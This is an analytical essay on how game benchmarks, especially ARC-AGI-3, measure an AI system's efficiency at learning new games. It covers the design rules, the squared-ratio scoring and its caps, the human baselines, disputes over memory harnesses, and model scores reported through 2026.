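Most of these comparisons rely on how quickly people learn. Tsividis and co-authors (2021) studied people on 90 Atari-style games and found that they learned new ones within minutes. The researchers also built EMPA, a program that learned about as efficiently as people did. EMPA represents its hypotheses about a game as a small simulator, in which objects have properties and affect each other when they touch, and plans by testing moves in it. It starts with built-in concepts of objects, agents with goals, and interactions between them.

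People may begin a new game with even more prior knowledge. Dubey and co-authors (2018) took a simple platform game and disguised parts of it, such as the ladders, without changing the underlying problem. Removing some of the familiar cues raised the time people needed from about two minutes to more than twenty. General expectations mattered a great deal, such as that distinct objects are important and that things that look alike behave alike.

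People bring prior knowledge to new games. Someone who sees a key and a locked door, for example, already has a plan. By one estimate in Popular Science, a reinforcement learning agent driven by curiosity may need four million key presses, or 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. That is about 1,100 times as long as the two minutes people took on the original game, but only about 110 times as long as the twenty they took on the disguised version. This rough comparison suggests that much of the human advantage in such games comes from prior knowledge. Better learning may explain some of the remaining factor of 110, but so may prior knowledge, since the disguised game didn't remove everything people know.

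Changing only how the game looked made these people play much worse, as it had the Breakout agents in the earlier tests on repainted games. But the people recovered within a single session, while the agents needed tens of millions of frames.

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) argues that new games should be intuitive to average players, because the aim is to measure human-like adaptation to a world that people live in. That aim is sensible for a machine that will work alongside people. But games that match human expectations are less suitable for measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, where prior knowledge belongs in the denominator, because a low score could reflect either slow learning or the wrong expectations.

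Testers could tell these apart by giving people and models the same games twice, once with normal pictures and once disguised. If the human scores fell to the models' level, prior knowledge would explain most of the gap. Language models would probably score lower on the disguised versions too, since their training text contains a great deal about keys and doors.

### Leaks, shared habits and training for the test

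Once a game is published, a model may have trained on it. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) cites online repositories at Stanford and Dresden that hold the formal rules of many General Game Playing games. The code for GVGAI-LLM is also public, and several of its games, such as Sokoban, are famous. AI GameStore keeps 90 of its 100 games private, but this helps only as long as they stay private. Lukas Donkers, who spoke for ARC-AGI-3's makers, told Push to Talk that if ARC-AGI-3's private games leaked, AI companies could train on them. Testing a company's model on its own servers already requires sending the game screens to those servers. The problem is worst for the top-100 proposal, because players write guides to popular games within days of release and outsiders can't check what a model was trained on.

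Games kept secret from a player can still share conventions that it has learned elsewhere. In the Video Game Description Language, almost every event results from two objects touching, so an agent can start well in any game by touching one object of each kind. AI GameStore's original games came from many studios, but a single language model wrote all 100 adaptations to the same specification, which required keyboard controls, several levels and a score that rises with progress. A player that has learned to press keys and watch the score can use that approach in all of them.

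A developer can go further and train an agent for the whole family of games. If AI GameStore's process takes 30 minutes per game, a company could make 10,000 similar games in 5,000 hours, a small amount of time for a large laboratory. An agent trained on them might then do well on the 90 private games, just as an agent trained on thousands of CoinRun levels does well on new levels. Chollet would give the agent little credit for this because, although each private game would be new to it, the agent and its developers would already be familiar with that kind of game.

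A defender of such training can point out that people also practise on families of games, and that someone who has played fifty platform games learns the next one faster for that reason. A machine that had practised on enough kinds of game to pick up any human game in an afternoon would have the ability these tests are meant to measure. But testers can't infer that ability from success on games that resemble the practice set. They need games from makers who work independently of the machine's developers, ideally games that break the usual conventions.

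The top-100 proposal comes closest to this, because many separate studios compete to surprise their players, but it is also the hardest to carry out. At 20 hours per game, one attempt at all 100 games takes 2,000 hours of play. Models in AI GameStore took roughly 15 times as long as people, and at that rate an attempt would take 30,000 hours unless the model played many games at once. Online games can't pause for a slow player. Many games also lack a clear way to win. In *Red Dead Redemption*, the open-world western that Popular Science uses as an example, the player can shoot the villain and steal the horse without settling what the outlaw's life was for, so a tester would have to decide what counts as success.

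## How ARC-AGI-3 measures the learning of a new game

ARC-AGI-3 hides both the rules and the goal of each game, so a player has to find out what counts as winning before it can plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, released the benchmark in March 2026 and described it in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of static puzzles. The test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. These puzzles provide all the evidence at the start, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to gather evidence by acting, and every action can lower the score.

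### What the player sees and does

The benchmark has 135 games, each with at least six levels. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, and picks one action per turn. Depending on the game, the actions can include up to five keys, an undo and a click on a single cell. According to ARC Prize's documentation, four keys correspond to up, down, left and right, while the fifth might rotate an object in one game and select it in another. Some actions trigger a short animation, but nothing else moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

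At launch, the whole prompt given to a model was five short sentences. It began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest explained how to reply.

Suppose a level shows a blue square, grey walls and two striped tiles, one turned sideways. The player presses "up", and the square slides until it meets a wall. On its next slide it crosses a red cell, and one of the tiles turns 90 degrees. The tiles now match, and the level ends. Within a few actions, the player has learned a control, a mechanic and a likely goal. A harder level of this invented game would require all four abilities the designers want to measure: exploring, building a model of the game, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it.

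### Shortcuts the design rules block

The games rely only on Core Knowledge priors. A player may need to know that objects persist and collide, that a shape can be symmetrical or have an inside, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers leave out letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go", because these would let a player guess the goal from general knowledge. They also keep the games' informal names private and identify each game by a four-character code, such as ls20. Experience with other puzzle games can still help, since it leads players to expect that the first level will be easy and that an oddly coloured cell will do something.

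Every game has several mechanics, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoid games with a single mechanic that only get larger, because a player could repeat the solution to the first level at greater length. In the invented game, a later level might require the player to push a block into place first, so that the square stops on the red cell instead of sliding past it. An agent that had only stored the winning key presses for each earlier level could not solve this one by replaying them.

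The designers also specify that random play should win no more than once in 10,000 attempts on any level after the first, which serves as a tutorial. Their software checks this by building a map of the level, in which each distinct state is a point and each action is a line to the next state. From the map, the software calculates the chance that random actions will win, or sets bounds on it if the map is too large to complete. In the first level of ls20 the chance is exactly 1 in 355, which would be too high for any later level. If a level had five keys and any wrong press ended the attempt, a solution of five presses would give random play a 1 in 3,125 chance of winning, which is also too high. A solution of six presses would lower the chance to 1 in 15,625, which is within the limit.

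This rule does little to stop methodical search. A program that records which states it has visited, or learns which actions have no effect, can do much better than random play. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the two best entries in a 2025 preview competition worked this way. The scoring counts actions to discourage such methods.

### The novelty test

The designers want every game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. In practice, they test whether two games are probably too alike by checking if one program can solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test resembles Chollet's use of program length to measure how much there is to know about a task.

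Suppose two games each have a 400-line solution. The games fail the test if a single program of 400 lines or fewer solves both. If the two solutions share 300 lines, a program that solves both needs those 300 lines plus another 100 for each game, or 500 in total. This is over the 400-line limit, so the games pass even though three-quarters of each solution is the same.

The test is weaker still when the solutions differ in length. A program that solves both games also solves the one with the longer solution, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for that game, which makes up more than half of the combined length. If the designers always had the shortest programs, only pairs of games with equally long solutions could fail. In practice, programs are rarely that short, so the test may catch more pairs, but it is mainly a check for near-copies. An agent could still benefit from what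 two games that pass the test have in common.

### Public and private games

ARC Prize divides the games into 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones. It uses the semi-private games to test companies' models through their online interfaces, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the fully private ones for its prize competition. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for each public one, whereas in ARC-AGI-2 public puzzles outnumbered private ones by about ten to one.

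By design, the public games are easier than the private ones and leave out many of their mechanics. Anyone can run the public games on their computer at more than 2,000 frames per second, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), so practicing on them takes little effort. If the private games were similar, a developer could prepare a model for them by training it on imitations of the public ones, as with AI GameStore.

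The designers suspect that something similar happened with the earlier puzzles. When they tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the correct colours, although the prompt didn't mention the colours or the benchmark's name. This is good evidence that the model's training data contained such puzzles, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on them.

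ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. It has published a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves, much as the Brute replayed Atari games. ARC Prize also wants to exclude systems prepared specially for this kind of game. It can exclude such harnesses because it runs the official tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has trained a model on lookalike games.

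### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The benchmark's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. An action is a turn in which the player submits a move that affects the game. Reasoning and calls to tools don't count. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the agent took to complete it, then

level score = (h / a)²

A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over all games.

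Suppose a game has five levels, and the agent completes the first four.

| Level (and weight) | Human actions | Agent's actions | Ratio | Ratio squared | Squared ratio × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.03 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 4.03 / 15, or about 27%, even though it completes four of the five levels and never uses more than twice as many actions as the baseline. It would score 6.1 / 15, or about 41%, if the ratios were not squared, and about 43% if they were squared but the levels had equal weights.

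The weights reduce the value of the tutorial level, which an agent may pass by luck. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* is for five levels, as in this example, but the games have at least six. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the score, or about 5%, and the last is worth 6/21, or about 29%.

### Caps, and what changed in April

If an agent finishes a level in 2 actions and people take 20, its squared ratio is 100, enough to outweigh every other level. The March version of the benchmark therefore capped the score for each level at 100%. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize raised the cap to 115% because players who beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100% overall.

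The new cap evidently limits each level's score to 115% after the ratio is squared, so an agent reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. ARC Prize's official documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio first and states that an agent "can receive at most 1.15". ARC Prize's software notes also describe a per-level score cap of 115%. The revised technical report's text gives the same range, from 0 to 115%, but its equation contradicts this by capping the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow scores up to 1.15², or about 132%.

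The order of capping and squaring can change the score substantially. Suppose an agent takes far fewer actions than people on the first four of five levels and twice as many on the last. With the cap after squaring, it scores (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 85%. With the cap before squaring, it would score about 96%, and under the March rule, 75%.

A second cap prevents fast play on early levels from making up for levels the agent never finished. If the agent completes four of five levels, its score cannot exceed (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%. An agent cannot score more than 100% on any game.

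To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. By then the level is worth only (1/5)², or 4%, so the agent loses little on that level. But each level unlocks the next, so an agent that is very slow to understand level 2 never reaches the later levels, even if it would have played them well. The designers acknowledge that the cutoff may lower scores somewhat.

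The other April change was to the baseline, *h*. In March, *h* was the second-lowest number of actions among the human testers for that level. Since April it has been the median number among those who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people completed it. Suppose five people finish a level in 12, 18, 24, 30 and 45 actions. An agent that takes 24 would have scored (18/24)², or 56%, in March, but scores 100% under the new rule.

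ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the reason for this change. In at least one level, players had to make a choice before they could know which option was better, and the wrong one ruled out the shortest solution, so the second-best player's count partly reflected a lucky guess. ARC Prize puts the combined effect of the new baseline and level cap at about half a percentage point, which is small but more than any leading model's entire score at launch.

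### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize tested its games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, while ARC Prize's later account gives 458. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, of which 135 ended up in the benchmark. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level. After 20 minutes on a game, a tester asked them to wrap up, and after 30 they had to stop. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

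About ten people tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. "Humans solve 100%" means that every game in the benchmark met this condition, not that any one person solved all the games or that most people could solve any particular game. ARC Prize sent failed games back to their developers or left them out of the benchmark, so the figure would be 100% however hard the candidate games were on average.

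Requiring only two of ten testers to finish a game is also a low bar. If one person in five can finish a game, there is about a 62% chance that at least two of ten testers will. If only one person in ten can, the chance is still 26%, and a game that fails can be revised and tested again.

People completed every level in 145 (42%) of the 342 recorded attempts at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, compared with two of the 14 who tried bp35 and two of the 12 who tried sp80. The public games are easier than the private ones, so the completion rate for the private sets is probably lower.

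ARC Prize doesn't report an average human RHAE, but the records can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. Five of the public games had ten players each, and for these ARC Prize lists how many levels each player completed. If every completed level earned full marks, the average player would score 100% on r11l, 74% on ar25, 71% on vc33, 46% on ft09 and 44% on ka59. The mean is about 67%, and extra actions would lower it. *momom2's shortform*, an online critique, estimates average human performance at 40% to 80% by reading values off the report's graphs. A typical newcomer therefore scores well below 100%, partly because some people give up on a hard game when they can earn $5 sooner on another.

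### Objections to the scoring

Critics objected that the March baseline compared machines with unusually good players. The designers replied that leaving out the fastest player removed outliers, and that even the best first attempts used more actions than someone who already knew the game would need, but they then changed the baseline to the median.

The new baseline is still above average on hard levels, because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete them. Only two people finished the last level of sp80, so the slower of the two sets the standard. With so few players, one person's mistake can shift the baseline considerably, and the last levels carry the most weight. momom2 calls the baseline "very noisy" for a similar reason. A score of 100% shows that a system keeps up with people who manage to learn the game. That is a sensible goal, but a system that falls short of it may still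 do better than most people.

Another criticism, from momom2, is that squaring the ratio punishes below-human play for no good reason and makes the score informative only near human level. The designers reply that an unsquared ratio would give half marks to an agent that needs twice as many actions as people, and so would not distinguish near-human play from clearly worse play. They also want to penalise agents that try everything until something works.

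Squaring serves that purpose, but it makes a single score hard to interpret. An agent that finishes all five levels of a game with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. An agent that completes only the first three levels, with about 26% more actions than people, gets the same score, although it never solved the levels that combine the game's mechanics. Publishing completion rates beside the scores would separate these cases. The problem may be smaller in practice. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* noted that once a leading model grasps a game's mechanics, it generally uses about as many actions as people do. The scores of such models therefore depend mainly on how many levels they complete.

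Another objection is that the score ignores how much an agent thinks. An agent can spend an hour on each move, or write a simulator of what it has seen so far and search through millions of sequences in it, and only the moves it makes in the actual game count. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautions that people and machines are not measured on the same scale. The designers call their decision to measure efficiency only by actions "opinionated", and argue that fewer actions also mean less data used and less exposure to danger in the game. Their leaderboard shows the cost of each run separately.

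The score counts actions but not thinking. This is less of a loophole here than in a game with known rules, because an agent must take actions to get the observations it needs to build an accurate simulator. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent learned the game from little experience, but not that it did so with little computation. The score doesn't count human thinking either, but the human players were under time pressure. They were paid for each game they solved and not for saving actions, so they had good reason to try a move instead of working out its effect. This probably raised their action counts and made the human baseline easier to match for an agent that can compute for longer before each move.

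Finally, critics question whether people and models start with the same information. ARC Prize states that both received the same prompt and a list of the available actions, and that neither was told who had made the test. However, people see a coloured picture, while a model receives each frame as data through a programming interface. The designers reply that the format cannot be the obstacle, because a model that scored zero on one game solved almost all of it through the same interface once researchers gave it a suitable harness. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the harness let the model run code on its past observations, which may have made up for poor perception as well as poor strategy.

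The human testers also had some practice with the format, although each game was new to them. They got through about nine games per session, so by the last one they knew that the first level would be easy and that later levels would build on it. A model may have a similar advantage if its training data included the public games.

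## ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.5% to 100%, and what they show

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%. The models improved a great deal over those eight months, but ARC Prize also began testing them with software that lets them remember more between moves, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The table separates scores with and without this software. All scores are for the semi-private games.

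| Date (2026) | Model | Common harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8%* | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2%* | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%* | 100% |

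The three figures with an asterisk come from a news article by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, so they are less certain than the others. Most of the rest appear in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model but not the harness used. Its figures for GPT-6, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match scores reported elsewhere for runs that used the provider's memory features. The figures for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon probably come from such runs too.

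Scores on the 25 public games do not belong in this table because anyone can study those games and they are easier by design. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared a GPT-5.6 score of 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games.

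### Why the scores rose so steeply

The way ARC-AGI-3 adds up its levels makes progress look more sudden than it probably was. Later levels count for more, and a player reaches them only by finishing the earlier ones. Suppose a game has six levels, and an agent completes each level it reaches with the same probability *p* and earns full marks for it. Its expected score is

(p + 2p² + 3p³ + 4p⁴ + 5p⁵ + 6p⁶) / 21

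The agent scores 2.9% when *p* is 0.3, 15% when it is 0.6, and 64% when it is 0.9. Doubling its success on single levels from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore multiplies its score by about five.

Under these simplified assumptions, scores of 0.5%, 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7% correspond to success rates per level of roughly 9%, 47%, 74% and 90%. Real levels differ in difficulty and the models did not always earn full marks, so these rates are only illustrative. They still suggest that the models improved more steadily than the headline scores did. In July, when GPT-5.6 stood at 7.8%, the blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would put scores near the benchmark's maximum by the end of the year.

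### What the early models got wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The recordings pair each action with the model's written reasoning, so the analysts could look for the move where a run went wrong.

The most common error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, was noticing what an action does without understanding how the game works as a whole. In the game cd82, the player copies a target picture by lining up a bucket and dipping it. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotates the bucket, and by its sixth that another pours paint, but it never combined these facts into a method for producing the picture. In another game, cn04, it discovered at step 23 how to rotate and place an object, but then worked towards the wrong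 target and tracked a progress bar that did not exist.

The models also applied general knowledge where it did not fit. Although the new games left out familiar pictures, the models misidentified them as famous games, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Boulder Dash. GPT-5.5 identified ls20, a game about key combinations, as possibly Breakout, with bricks at the top and the central object as the ball. Chollet's imaginary program, which copies the action from the most similar stored situation, would fail in much the same way.

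Both errors look like failures of understanding, although a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what determined its moves. The first error could also be a failure of memory, since a player that notices one fact on step 4 and another on step 6 can combine them only if it retains both.

### What a harness keeps between moves

OpenAI looked into this after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans that had led to them. The harness also deleted the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells (64 × 64), so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 screens.

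OpenAI then changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction lets the model continue from a summary when the conversation becomes too long, instead of losing the beginning. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first. These results do not show how much each setting contributed.

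OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 therefore still scored below the average tester, but much closer to 48% than to 100%, which represents a good human performance.

In September, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features of the company that made the model. For GPT-6 Astra, these features carry the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condense the history of long games. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

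| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning effort generally raises scores with the Standard harness but hardly affects them with the Provider Adapter. Astra was an exception on the Standard harness, where it scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its reasoning in the notes it is allowed to keep. The scores alone cannot confirm that, and a replication would be useful before anyone relies heavily on it.

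Remembering also saved money, because the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens than the other harness across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Which kinds of help are fair

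A harness can give a model the solution to a game as well as memory. In an experiment with Duke University, researchers wrote a harness by hand for one ARC-AGI-3 game, and Claude Opus 4.6's score on that game rose from zero to 97.1%. The Decoder reported that the same model with the same harness scored 0% on a game the researchers had not prepared for. The harness relied on their understanding of the first game, which did not help the model with the second.

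In his reply to OpenAI's experiment, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

That seems the right place to draw the line, because the only facts about a game in the retained reasoning are those the model worked out while playing it. The human testers also remembered their earlier moves rather than starting each move from a page of notes, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played.

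ARC Prize nevertheless has reasons to keep the Standard harness. It believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and a shared interface allows direct comparison between companies. Researchers can also read whatever the model carries forward. In Faisal's figures, the Standard harness still separates the leading models, with Fable 5.2 about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and 31 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, while their scores with provider features are within three points of one another. But these gaps may partly reflect skill at taking notes rather than skill at learning games.

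### Searching, writing programs and taking notes

The methods used to play ARC-AGI-3 vary widely in how much knowledge of the game they involve. The simplest is a methodical search of states and actions, which the best entries in the 2025 preview competition used. Such a program can complete a level without representing what any object does or why the level ended. What it learns about one level is of little use in the next, and it takes more actions than it would if it knew how the game worked.

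*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has the model write the game's rules as a program. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes code that predicts what each action will do, checks the code against everything that has happened so far, and plans its next moves by running the code.

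In the invented game from the previous section, the blue square slides until it meets a wall, so the model might write a program that moves the square in the chosen direction until the next cell is grey. On the second slide, a striped tile turns, which the program did not predict. The model might add a rule that crossing a red cell turns the tile, but a rule that every second slide turns the tile would fit the record equally well. To decide between them, the model can make a slide for which they predict different results, such as a third slide that crosses a red cell. Once the program predicts the game correctly, the model can use it to search for a solution without taking any actions in the game.

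An agent with such a program would pass several of the tests for understanding proposed earlier. Exhaustive search in chess would too, but a programmer gives it the rules, whereas the model here has to discover them.

Zeng and colleagues report 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has not verified either score. The researchers also reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the total even if the rerun is no better on average. For example, if a game is equally likely to yield 60 or 100, one run averages 80, but rerunning after every 60 and keeping the higher score averages 90 (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80). Still, Alberto gives Opus 4.8's official score as 1.5%, and neither easier games nor reruns plausibly explain so large a difference. Models were evidently capable of much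 of what these games require before they could play them without help.

Astra developed something similar without being told to. In its notes, it reduced each game to a private shorthand of objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. For the game s5i5, it recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and an ordered list of which to extend, retract or shorten. For wa30, it recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen such notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra and written equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

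The notes are much better than the early models' talk of Breakout because they describe how the parts of a game affect each other, but they don't prove that Astra used them to choose its moves. Stronger evidence comes from runs with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model execute its own code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. That comparison would have exposed a wrong model of the patrols. However, Astra did some of its reasoning in code during these runs, and the human testers had no such tool.

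Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 competition for research papers. Faisal reports that they gave a model the complete record of what it had seen and done, instead of a summary, and let it search that record with code. The model therefore did not have to predict which details would matter later.

### Was memory the bottleneck?

One explanation for the late scores is that models could always have played these games but kept forgetting what they had found out. There is strong evidence that memory affects scores. The games and the models' weights stayed the same, yet Astra gained 37 points when it moved from its best Standard setting to its best Provider Adapter setting, and 80 points at low effort. Gemini 4 Argon's score roughly doubled, if Faisal's figures are right.

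In the simplified picture above, a rise from 62.7% to 99.9% is a smaller gain per level, from solving about nine levels in ten to solving nearly all of them. Occasional memory lapses on long levels could account for the difference, because an agent that fails a level also loses every later one.

But something other than memory must account for most of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's and Astra's scores when both had retained reasoning and compaction. With these features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games in OpenAI's experiment. Astra never scored below 96.7% with them on the semi-private games, even with reasoning effort set to none. When neither model could keep its private reasoning, Astra also scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 had in July.

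Memory is part of understanding a game. Someone who discovers that red cells turn tiles but forgets it a moment later has not learned the game, however good the inference was. Retaining a train of thought mostly preserves its conclusions, which helps only if they are correct. If GPT-5.5 had been able to remember its theory that ls20 was Breakout, it might have kept acting on it for longer.

### Did companies train for this kind of game?

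A less flattering explanation is that the companies trained their models on large numbers of similar games. Outsiders cannot check this directly. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain, and The Decoder notes that the company developed the model after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. That timing is weak evidence by itself, because ARC Prize had shown an early version of the benchmark in the summer of 2025.

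Better evidence comes from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder reports that its improvement on Witness was far smaller, and that its score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

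Opus 5 stated that puzzle's hidden rules before acting, so it must have relied on prior knowledge rather than learning them from the game. Ning says the pattern fits training on data from this genre. It also fits a model that was trained on a wide range of writing about puzzle games and guesses boldly. The smaller gain on Witness is harder to interpret, because ARC-AGI-3's scoring magnifies moderate improvements, and a test that combines its game scores differently would show a smaller gain for the same change in skill. The result also covers only Opus 5, not the later models that reached the top of the table.

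The public contest shows that preparation can work. From March to November 2026, thousands of teams submitted systems built for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize scored them on games it keeps fully private, and Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The runner-up, the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, finished 1.40 points behind Tufa Labs and 11.86 points ahead of an NVIDIA team, according to the initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The winning systems run offline, so they cannot use GPT-6 or Claude. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 5.81% in ARC Prize's own test in October.

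People who knew what kind of game to expect could therefore build a system for that one family of games and score around 70% on games neither they nor the system had seen. The comparison with DeepSeek is loose because the games and harnesses differ, and a contest score does not separate the effect of training from that of the software around the model. No team won the $700,000 Grand Prize.

Every company has had access to the public games, though, so access alone is not enough for a high score. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 2.55% on the games, according to ARC Prize, although it solved 81.7% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did only slightly better on those puzzles, at 83.9%, but scored 72.44% on the games. The two models may have had different harnesses, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, a model that can infer a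 rule from a few finished examples may not be able to find one by acting.

### Have the models learned to learn games?

The most direct evidence that AI systems have learned how these games work is the number of actions they use. ARC Prize reports that Astra, at maximum effort and with the Provider Adapter, finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median successful human. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level, without being told the rules or the goal. A system that acted at random or tried every possibility would have needed many more actions than people, so Astra must have drawn correct conclusions from few observations.

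The score can no longer measure how efficient such play is. An agent that uses 51.7% fewer actions than humans on a level would earn (1 / 0.483)², or 429%, but level scores are capped at 115%. The total for a game cannot exceed 100%. The difference between 99.9% and 100% therefore does not show whether GPT-6.2 needs only half as many actions as GPT-6.

Chollet's definition of efficiency also takes into account what a learner knew beforehand, so these action counts do not settle how Astra's efficiency compares with a person's. Astra's training covered vastly more text, and probably more puzzle games, than any tester had met. Time pressure probably also raised the testers' action counts. The counts do show that Astra needed little experience of the particular game it was playing. The agents that had to relearn Breakout after a small change to the picture needed far more.

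Practice on similar games and real learning can both contribute to a high score, as they can for people. A model that had practised on thousands of puzzle games would still have to find out which rules apply in a new one. In cd82, for example, it would have to discover that the bucket must be lined up before it is dipped. Running the same models on independently made games, with the same effort and memory, would help show how widely the skill generalises. The Witness results provide a little evidence on this, but they predate Astra.

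ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format and that its games are deterministic with fixed goals, unlike most of what people have to learn. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas, not only applying known ones.
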